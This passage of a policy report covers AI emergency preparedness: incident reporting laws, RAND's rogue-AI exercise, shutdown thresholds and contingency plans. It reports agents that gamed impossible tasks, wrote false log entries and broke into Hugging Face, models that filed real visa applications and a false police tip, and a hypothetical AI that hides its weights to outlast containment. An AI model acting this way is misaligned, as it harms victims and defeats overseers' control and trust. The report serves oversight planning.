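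Other officials tried to find out what had happened. In a July 31 letter, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In September, Senator Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

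Officials had to ask because they depended on what OpenAI chose to tell them, as IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* noted soon after the disclosure. According to Nolan, no US legislation required the company to disclose such incidents. The late information did little extra damage because the company had already ended the emergency. If the agents had still been attacking on July 23, officials would have started their response at least 12 days after the first break-in.

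### Was this an ordinary security failure?

Some security specialists see little new in the incident apart from the attacker. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly familiar lessons, such as isolating machines that run code and watching for misused credentials. It says that what is new is the operator's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes". An expert interviewed by Scientific American also thought the agent had invented no wholly new hacking method, though its persistence and ability to combine several flaws stood out.

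Much of the timeline supports the sceptics. OpenAI switched off safeguards for the test, did not run its reasoning monitors during it, and failed to pass a warning from one team to another. Companies made mistakes like these long before AI agents existed. Better security practice might well have prevented the incident, and Hugging Face contained its part with standard measures.

But an ordinary intruder brings its own computers, whereas OpenAI supplied these attackers with computing power, launched more of them on July 10 and 11, and had trained them to be persistent. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Fixing the compromised service on July 5 was the right response to a software flaw, but the agents got around the fix within days because they still had the same impossible tasks and the same reasons to cheat.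 The sceptics are right about most of the defences, but a response plan also has to include stopping the model, which an ordinary security team may not think to do or be authorised to do.

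## How would a government learn of an emergency and decide that it is real?

So far, governments have learned about misbehaving AI agents mainly from the companies involved, and usually after the event. New laws set reporting deadlines, but most deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, and in the best-documented cases most of the delay came before discovery. Even after a prompt report, officials have to work out what is causing the incident and whether to act before they are sure.

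### Who might see the first sign?

A developer has the best view of a system on its own servers, where it can read the agents' commands and often their written reasoning, but it can still miss a great deal. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew.

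Companies evidently find more incidents when they look for them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more of its own in September, along with a framework for reporting misalignment.

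An employee may be worried before the company is ready to report anything. California protects staff who report concerns if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). But staff also need to know whom to call. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional company whose worried employees don't know which official to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends a government hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with employees, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. An inspector on site could ask about a strange alert without waiting for the company to decide it was an incident.

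A cloud provider might notice stolen payment details or a new customer who suddenly rents many expensive chips, but it would often have trouble telling a rogue agent from an ordinary fraudster. The reporting duty in California's law falls on developers, not on the companies that rent out machines. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud providers to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident affecting their services, but an agent that pays its bills and leaves other customers alone might never cause such an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) left the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

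Victims usually can't identify the source of the damage they see. Hugging Face could not name the model that had attacked it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public in California can file a confidential report through a portal at the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The state must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. This is an understandable way to save staff time, but a victim's report could easily be the earliest one.

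Outside evaluators have revealed some recent incidents, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. A government evaluator such as AISI can tell ministers directly, but a private evaluator sees only what the developer allows and often needs permission to publish.

Intelligence agencies are the only watchers on this list whose main job is to warn the government. They might spot attack traffic abroad, or signs that a foreign developer was struggling to stop its system. But officials who took part in a RAND exercise on rogue agents noted that the US government has limited means of monitoring an AI system's behaviour and would need information from the owners of the affected networks. A modified open-weight model may have no developer watching it, which is why Matias and Zhang want incident reporting that doesn't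 depend on the leading companies.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026, along with one proposal.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
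| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office |
| US federal government | Voluntary | "Immediately" | Process still being designed in October 2026 |
| Ortega's proposal | Not law | Immediately, and within 24 hours of discovery | A government agency |

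California normally allows 15 days to report an incident. The legal text, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the report to give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The limit is 24 hours when there is a threat of death or serious injury, so a system quietly copying itself onto rented servers might not trigger the shorter limit. If its copies doubled every three days, there would be 32 times as many by the end of day 15.

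New York's law is similar to California's but sets a shorter deadline for reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports have the same contents as California's, and the public may file them too, as IRMI explains. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

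The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to submit an initial report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The five-day limit explicitly covers a model copying out its own weights, but that is a long time to wait for a report of the event that would make recall hardest.

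### What counts as an incident?

Reporting deadlines apply only to events that meet the reporting threshold. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. California's law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

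Voluntary guidance from US federal agencies uses a much wider definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Hoefer notes that such an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The July break-in would easily fit this definition, and the visa applications probably would too.

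The federal definition also has a gap, because "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an operator or an attacker. It would not cover a worm that a criminal had instructed to spread, even after the criminal had lost the ability to stop it. Somebody might still report the worm, because it would be a cyberattack under other rules. But a response team that asked only whether it was a control incident would misjudge how urgent it was.

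Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, but acknowledges that no agreed definition existed as of July 2025. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as events during training, testing and internal use. This would mean more paperwork and more false alarms, but it seems worthwhile, since the warnings OpenAI missed in June and early July were the only ones early enough to prevent the break-in.

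Companies also have a reason not to report incidents. A candid report may record what engineers knew and when, which Hoefer points out is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early reporting, and the White House's AI task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

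### Can the recipient do anything?

California's Office of Emergency Services, which is at least an emergency agency, has to review developers' reports, but the reporting provisions give it no power to stop a model. The office or the state's attorney general may pass a report to the federal government but doesn't have to, and must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security first. A timely, accurate report could therefore stay with people who can't act on it. Developers may also send the urgent 24-hour reports to a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction instead of this office.

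In New York, the reports go to a financial regulator. According to Davis Polk, an office within it will administer the law and enforce parts of it alongside the state attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fines give companies a reason to report, but they won't stop an agent during an emergency. The EU's AI Office has more direct influence because the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but this regulatory procedure was not designed for an emergency measured in hours.

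The US federal government would be the natural recipient of incident reports, though it has the weakest claim to them. In October, President Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents. If that process becomes strict enough, California and New York can both accept it in place of their own, so a company in the middle of an emergency would not have to write several reports to different offices.

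### The case for 24 hours

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system for the US. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident. Suppose a company had claimed that its model could not help a novice attack critical infrastructure, and then found someone using it to attack an electricity substation. Nobody would need to debate whether this was serious, because it would contradict a claim in the company's national security case.

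The company would then have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovery, through a telephone line or email address monitored around the clock. The agency would coordinate containment if needed. Ortega takes the deadline from other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism, and airlines must report accidents immediately. These industries also report near misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator notified the regulator because a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

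Developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. A larger limitation is that the proposal covers only publicly released systems and leaves open how to treat open-weight models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model, which the proposal would not cover. Ortega says companies could in principle also write such cases for systems they use internally, and the events of 2026 are a good reason to do so.

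Even then, the 24-hour limit alone would have changed little in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the break-in a day after discovering it. A duty to report near misses would have mattered more, because a report on the compromised internal service would have been due by July 6, two days before the agents reached the internet. An official who received that report would still have needed to understand what it meant.

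Ortega also gives examples of governments acting on a warning. US aviation authorities shut down the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. They already controlled the airspace and could talk to the pilots. After the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation. No AI agency has control or communication channels comparable to those of the aviation authorities, so a fast report would not lead to an equally fast response.

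### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Once a warning reaches the top of a government, officials have to decide what they are dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested this. It simulated a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior US officials who advise the president in a crisis. RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 people each time. Of the 50 places, 17 went to current or former government principals and staff, including former deputy secretaries, and 33 to analysts at RAND and elsewhere. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

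In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to recommend a response although nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that the attackers are AI agents outside anybody's control. They have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

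Attribution, or establishing who or what is behind an attack, dominated the first turn in all four runs. Players said that an attack from China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the US would want a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, the US would need China's rapid help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The US could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, and a wrong guess could start a war with the country whose help it most needed.

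The players also looked for "no-regret" options, which make sense whoever is responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This weakens the finding that attribution is decisive, because much of the early containment could go ahead without it. Attribution was still decisive for diplomacy and military action.

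Other uncertainties held the players back. They feared further attacks, which pushed them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. They wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, but didn't know which systems those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They had no list of vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their measures would do.

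In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China set up in advance. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone would use to coordinate. The two groups that discussed the public disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines or tell them to leave the machines alone. Many players thought an effective response to agents this widespread might be nearly impossible.

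The exercise is good evidence of what experienced people would want to know, but weaker evidence of how a real crisis would go. RAND wrote the scenario to be extreme, and the briefing in the second turn told the players what was behind the attack. Real investigators might need longer than a week, or reach only a probable conclusion. RAND has suggested future runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly. These would show whether quick attribution helps as much as earlier players expected.

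Besides attributing an incident to a country, responders need to know which model is running and on whose machines to work out whom to call. Hugging Face knew that its attacker was an AI agent, but that was not enough for it to know to call OpenAI. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents, and the federal guidance says developers should preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a team that could capture and analyse a copy of the model. They noted that most people with these skills work for AI companies, and one of those companies might be the suspect.

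### How sure does an official have to be?

Officials will rarely be certain in time, so they need a way to decide how much certainty is enough. The simplest method compares the expected harm from shutting down with the expected harm from doing nothing. Let C be the harm a shutdown would cause, L the harm it would avert if the alarm is true, and p the probability that the alarm is true. Shutting down causes harm C either way. Doing nothing leads to harm L with probability p, or p × L on average. Shutting down therefore does less harm on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

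Assume, for illustration, that a shutdown costs $1 billion and would avert $50 billion of harm. An official should then act on any alarm with at least a 1 in 50 (2%) chance of being real, even if it is 98% likely to be false. People buy fire insurance against events that are less likely than this.

The formula assumes that the shutdown works. If copies of the system have already spread and a shutdown would avert only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 20%. Cheap partial measures have a lower threshold. Isolating one data centre, at an assumed cost of $10 million and with the same one-tenth effect, would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%. The no-regret options in RAND's exercise rest on this arithmetic, which is a reason to start with small steps.

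Repeated false alarms are a bigger problem. A government that acted on 50 alarms, each with a 2% chance of being real, would spend $50 billion and on average prevent one $50 billion disaster. It would only break even, even before counting the loss of trust. After a dozen needless shutdowns, operators may start to argue or delay. That would make the next shutdown less effective, so an alarm would have to be more likely to be real to justify ordering one.

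Serious emergencies are also rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and one event in 10,000 is a real emergency. An alarm then has only about a 0.9% chance of being real, which is below the 2% threshold. If a second monitor of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 47%, but only if the two monitors are independent. The same false entry could mislead two monitors that read the same logs, and OpenAI's agents had practised writing false entries. Calling the cloud provider or the victim may therefore provide better evidence than checking the developer's data again.

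Checking takes time, though, and harm may grow in the meantime. Suppose that one day of investigation would settle the question, and that a real emergency would do an extra $5 billion of damage during that day. Waiting would cost nothing if the alarm is false and $6 billion if it is true, including $1 billion for the later shutdown. Acting at once would cost $1 billion in either case, so the official should do so only if the probability of a real emergency is above one in six, or about 17%, and should otherwise investigate first. If the day's delay would do $49 billion of damage instead, the threshold for acting at once falls back to 2%. The official therefore needs to estimate how fast the harm is growing as well as how likely the emergency is to be real.

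All of these numbers would be guesses in a real emergency. RAND's players could not estimate the side effects of their own measures, and C might include harm to patients in hospitals that rely on the systems officials switch off. Nobody has a record of past emergencies from which to calculate p. The formula is still useful because officials have to state their assumptions to use it, and can then see which ones matter. It would be most useful before an emergency, when officials have time to argue about the figures and turn them into simple triggers.

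Wasil and colleagues recommended such triggers in 2024, along with drills and a government unit that would alert national security advisers. A trigger could be an observable fact, such as a developer being unable to account for a running copy of its most capable model. Agreeing on one in advance may be hard. Players in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* struggled to decide when a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks went from a routine problem to a national crisis. In their scenario the state had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure of governance. A minister in that position would have a strong reason to ask for more evidence than the decision requires.

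## What should a government contingency plan contain?

A contingency plan settles in advance who takes charge when a trigger fires, whom to call, what officials may switch off and how the country will manage without it. Players in RAND's exercise wanted such a plan regardless of who was behind the attack. According to Smith and colleagues, they thought the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities it would require. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US government's National Preparedness Report left out AI risks.

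Researchers have published several frameworks for a government contingency plan, but no agency could follow one as written in an emergency. Each framework covers only some of what a plan needs, and the frameworks differ on which emergencies the plan should address.

### What the frameworks cover

Somani and colleagues focus on preparation. They want governments and developers to agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control. They also want governments to track computing resources, and developers to write and practise escalation protocols. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but warn that these may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

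Another RAND paper, *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* (Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, 2025), argues that this planning is urgent. According to Gruetzemacher, its outline focuses on the institutions and governance a response would require.

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, is mostly about precautions. It recommends that organisations ask what setting each AI system works in, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do, and then cut the permissions to the minimum. Emergency responders would want the same information, because it shows what a system could damage and which services would stop if someone switched the system off. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect.

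Gruetzemacher's framework is most useful for the response itself. It doesn't cover detection, verification or international coordination, and Gruetzemacher says it needs significant further work before anyone could implement it.

### Three classes of severity

The framework has three levels, the first two of which come from Gruetzemacher. The first separates extremely costly cases from impossible ones, and the second divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental loss of control. The third matches adversarial and accidental cases to containment measures in three classes of severity.

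| Class | Restrictions on infrastructure | Measures in adversarial cases | Measures in accidental cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinating with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separating national networks, emergency controls on computing |
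| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links between infrastructure |

The July 2026 break-in would probably be Class 0, because OpenAI could end it on its own servers. A Class 0 incident can still do a lot of harm. In an example Gruetzemacher published two months before the break-in, an agent in a data centre spreads malware that exploits many unknown software flaws before staff detect and terminate the agent.

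Moving from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to sharply increase the number of data centres under restrictions. If an incident has spread beyond one data centre, the cause is probably a group of cooperating agents or a system with copies in many places, so Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that only two or three sites would need restrictions. A plan that relies on restricting data centres one at a time may therefore fail early.

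Class 2 measures could affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where human disempowerment is imminent, this has been verified with extremely high confidence, and leaders at the highest political level have approved. But Gruetzemacher concedes that reaching such confidence may take time, and suggests that operators might need a protocol for shutting down by default if they can't reach the people in charge. This rule would be dangerous, because an attacker could black out a country just by cutting its leaders' communications.

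To classify an adversarial incident, responders would assess how capable the system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. A weak system with little access is a nuisance, but a swarm of weak agents spread across cloud services and household devices is much harder to remove. A highly capable system that has only just escaped may still depend on machines that responders can identify, which Gruetzemacher describes as a short window of vulnerability. The worst case is that it gets through this window and becomes entrenched. For accidents, responders would assess how fast events unfold, instead of capability, and how deep the problem goes. A financial flash crash is fast but may be shallow. If a society slowly forgets how to run its infrastructure without AI, the problem is deep and no emergency stop would fix it.

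Gruetzemacher proposes that each class of containment become available once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would do. Proportionality is sensible, but officials should weigh the damage from containment against the damage they expect it to prevent, not the damage already done. Suppose containment would cost $1 billion and the total damage so far is doubling every day. Officials who wait for the damage to reach $1 billion will act three days later than officials who act at $125 million, and the country will suffer another $875 million of harm during those three days.

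### Disagreements about scope

The frameworks differ in how broadly they define loss of control. Gruetzemacher deliberately plans only for catastrophic cases, while Somani and colleagues include oversight failures that are only potentially catastrophic. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at the scale of a major natural disaster, but also covers the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction.

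Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for preparing for much smaller events. Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In complicated systems whose parts depend tightly on each other, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices are. Putting AI agents into such systems makes these accidents more likely. Each might cost millions to billions of dollars, well below a national catastrophe, but the total could consume much of the benefit of AI.

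A government can use different definitions for different decisions. It could use a broad definition for opening the plan, so that a duty officer starts making calls when oversight has failed, and reserve drastic measures for the higher classes of incident. Opening the plan takes little effort, and staff who have used it for several minor incidents will be better at handling a serious one. But officials may become so used to minor incidents that they treat a serious one as routine.

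The frameworks also differ on whether to plan for cases that may be unrecoverable. Gruetzemacher would rather work on making such cases recoverable. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled equipment, and power stations could keep a physical off switch that no hacker can bypass. Stix and colleagues think that society will probably become vulnerable to loss of control as it gives increasingly capable systems more access. They include emergency plans among the measures that would keep this vulnerability from leading to disaster.

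Nobody responding to an emergency will know whether it is recoverable or unrecoverable in Gruetzemacher's sense, so a plan has to work under that uncertainty. Gruetzemacher also considers cases where containment delays an unrecoverable outcome without stopping the system, and that delay would be worth planning for.

Finally, a government could write a separate plan for AI or add an annex to its existing cyber plan. Governments already know how to write cyber plans, and *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) gives five steps: survey the threats, set objectives, develop courses of action, draft the plan, and evaluate the risks to the plan. An annex could reuse the cyber plan's staff, contacts and exercises. Gruetzemacher, however, considers loss of control a distinct policy area that needs dedicated planning, and warns against designing defences only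 for human attackers. A cyber team may know how to expel an intruder but not how to find every checkpoint of a model, and an accidental loss of control might not involve an intrusion.

RAND's exercise suggests a compromise in which the response would begin with the same duty officer and the same first calls whether or not AI caused the emergency. An AI annex would then set out its own triggers, experts and stopping measures. With two separate plans, officials in the exercise would have had to guess the cause of the attack before they could choose one.

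### The parts of a plan

The table lists ten parts that a contingency plan needs. The frameworks mostly don't specify which office should own each part, so the owners listed are suggestions based on who has the necessary information or authority.

| Part | Purpose | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers and severity levels | To start the response and limit how far it goes | National security staff |
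| Lead agency | To put one official in charge | Chosen in advance by the head of government |
| Contact lists | To reach people who can stop a system | Lead agency, with updates from companies |
| Experts on call | To identify the model and check what companies say | Government AI institute |
| Measures approved in advance | To allow cheap steps without a new decision | Ministers and their lawyers |
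| Backup for services | To keep hospitals, payments and utilities working | Operators, under their regulators |
| Public communication | To tell people what to do if networks fail | Civil protection agency |
| Preservation of evidence | To show what the system did and where it went | Companies at first, then investigators |
| Recovery | To restore services safely | Emergency management agency and regulators |
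| Drills | To find the parts that don't work | Lead agency, with outside observers |

*Triggers.* The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. It recommends that technical staff and executives agree on their responses before a system crosses a threshold. These indicators are useful for deciding when to watch a model more closely, but they would make poor triggers for a shutdown because researchers have already seen some of these behaviours in the laboratory and no emergency followed. A better trigger for a shutdown is a failure of control, such as an agent that keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it.

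*Lead agency.* Wasil and colleagues point out that AI emergencies could cut across the usual boundaries between departments. The warning unit they recommend would also forecast dangerous capabilities and coordinate departments, but it wouldn't necessarily have the authority to give orders, so the plan also has to say who commands the response. After the July break-in, federal and state officials pursued OpenAI separately. That was tolerable because the emergency was over, but during a live emergency, answering their questions would take engineers away from searching for copies.

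The plan should include a contact list with at least two people at each AI developer, cloud company and large data centre who can personally stop a running job, and a way to reach them that doesn't depend on the internet. A company's general number is of little use at night. Each developer should also have an inventory of its models and their saved versions ready to hand over.

*Experts on call.* The government will need agreements with several AI companies, so that its advisers don't all work for the one whose model has escaped. It should be just as careful about advice from AI, and responders shouldn't take containment advice from the system they are trying to contain or from copies of it. In a fictional scenario by Wasil and colleagues, an AI assistant suggests ways to make its own container more secure, and the scientists don't fully understand why the changes should work.

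*Measures approved in advance.* For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each requiring approval at a higher level than the last. A duty officer might be allowed to ask a cloud company to isolate one customer's machines, while a minister would have to approve disconnecting a whole region. Responders keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. In accidental cases, an automatic circuit breaker could act before any person responds.

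*Public communication.* If rogue AI agents had compromised the telephone and data networks, a government couldn't rely on its website, and people might not trust phone calls from officials, since AI can imitate them. Civil protection agencies should therefore be ready to use broadcast radio and local officials, and should write the first messages in advance. To do so, they have to decide whether to tell people to disable dangerous machines or stay away from them.

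*Preservation of evidence.* Switching off a computer stops an agent but erases the computer's working memory, which may show what the agent was doing and where it sent copies. Where it is safe, responders should first cut the machine's network connection, then copy its memory and disks, and then turn it off. This creates another copy of a dangerous model, so they should store it offline and record everyone who has access. Network records from outside the affected machines are especially valuable because agents can fake their own logs.

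Kotila and colleagues advise planners to run exercises, document the lessons and keep the plan up to date. Most AI exercises so far have been discussions. RAND, for instance, brought together 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France to play Cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. Discussions can expose disagreements among ministers, but they don't test whether a phone number works. A government should also call a data centre without warning, ask it to isolate a harmless test program, and measure how long that takes.

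### Keeping services running and recovering

Containment may do more immediate damage than the AI system has done. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shocks to supply chains, and that losing power would be worse. Containment does further harm every day it lasts, and it has to last until responders have removed the threat.

Investing in backups such as paper records and spare payment systems can therefore make a government more willing to act early against a rogue AI. Suppose that containment costs $100 million a day, that clearing the affected machines takes ten days, and that acting would avert $50 billion of harm if the alarm is real. The total cost is $1 billion, so by the formula for acting under uncertainty, officials should act if the alarm has at least a 2% chance of being real. If backups reduced the daily cost by 70%, the threshold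 would fall to 0.6%. Without backups, it would rise to 10% if clearing the machines took 50 days.

Gruetzemacher makes the same argument without the numbers and recommends starting with food, medical supplies and power. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no country has acted on their findings. Gruetzemacher also suggests that better preparation could deter an AI system from trying to seize control. That claim is much more speculative, because it assumes the system would weigh its chances and correctly judge how determined governments are.

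Operators of essential services should prepare specifically for losing their AI systems. A hospital may have a generator for power cuts but no staff who remember how to schedule surgery without AI. Some firms will also find that their backup depends on the same model, sold by another supplier under a different name. Regulators could ask each essential service how long it can run without AI and have it demonstrate this once a year.

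Restoring services too early could undo the containment. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that governments are relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles and restarts the model. Such a system would be slow, but it would have learned from its first failure. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that data centres restart in a safe mode with limited functions until checks are complete. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the system was gone, but few governments would pay for this unless the threat had been close to existential.

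A recovery should be judged on more than its speed. Gruetzemacher also asks whether a country can still change course afterwards and whether power has become more concentrated. A government that restored every service within a week but kept its emergency powers for years would have recovered badly.

### Is planning for an unprecedented event just guesswork?

Wasil and colleagues argue that governments can plan for a large-scale loss of control, even though nobody has ever managed one and a sceptic could reasonably call any plan guesswork. They say that experts in pandemics and counterterrorism also prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. The US government has an office for pandemic preparedness that watches for biological threats, makes sure plans exist and briefs the president, although it can't predict which pathogen will come next. Wasil and colleagues don't expect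 reality to match their scenarios. For each one, they ask how the government would detect the threat, what it could do and what is missing.

The comparison with pandemic and counterterrorism planning is helpful, but AI planners have less evidence to work from. Epidemiologists can study past pandemics, and counterterrorism officials can study past attacks, while the closest precedents for loss of control of AI are small incidents and laboratory tests. Even with a long historical record, planners can prepare for the wrong threat. Britain entered the COVID-19 pandemic with a plan written mainly for influenza and had to improvise many of its most important measures.

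Much of what planners learn from a scenario is useful even if the scenario never happens. The list of vulnerable infrastructure that the players in RAND's exercise lacked would be just as useful after an ordinary cyberattack. Contact lists, backup services and a clear chain of command would also help in almost any version of the emergency. Detailed instructions for defeating a particular kind of rogue AI are guesswork, so planners should spend less effort on them. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on advanced AI to develop mostly through crises. If they are right, officials without a plan will also have to guess, and they will have less time than planners do now.

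### What AI companies are rehearsing

AI companies have done some planning of their own, though much of it concerns politics. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working out how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

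According to Curi, the work includes stress-testing worst cases but is mainly about educating members of Congress. The executives want to influence the laws politicians will turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and don't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

On the technical side, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. Gruetzemacher thinks that unless regulation changes considerably, developers are probably the only ones who can stop an adversarial incident while it is still Class 0, and wants each developer to have its own plan for managing a loss of control. A government should ask to see those plans and rehearse with the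 companies. It should also make its own public announcements on matters such as whether the water is safe, because a company that has been rehearsing how to handle blame is not the best source of that advice.

### A Class 1 emergency from trigger to recovery

This invented example assumes that the law allows each step. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, a developer finds that its agents have copied a model to machines rented from a cloud company with a stolen payment card. The developer can't access those machines. It calls the government's duty officer, and the situation meets a trigger agreed in advance, which is that a copy is running and its developer can't stop it.

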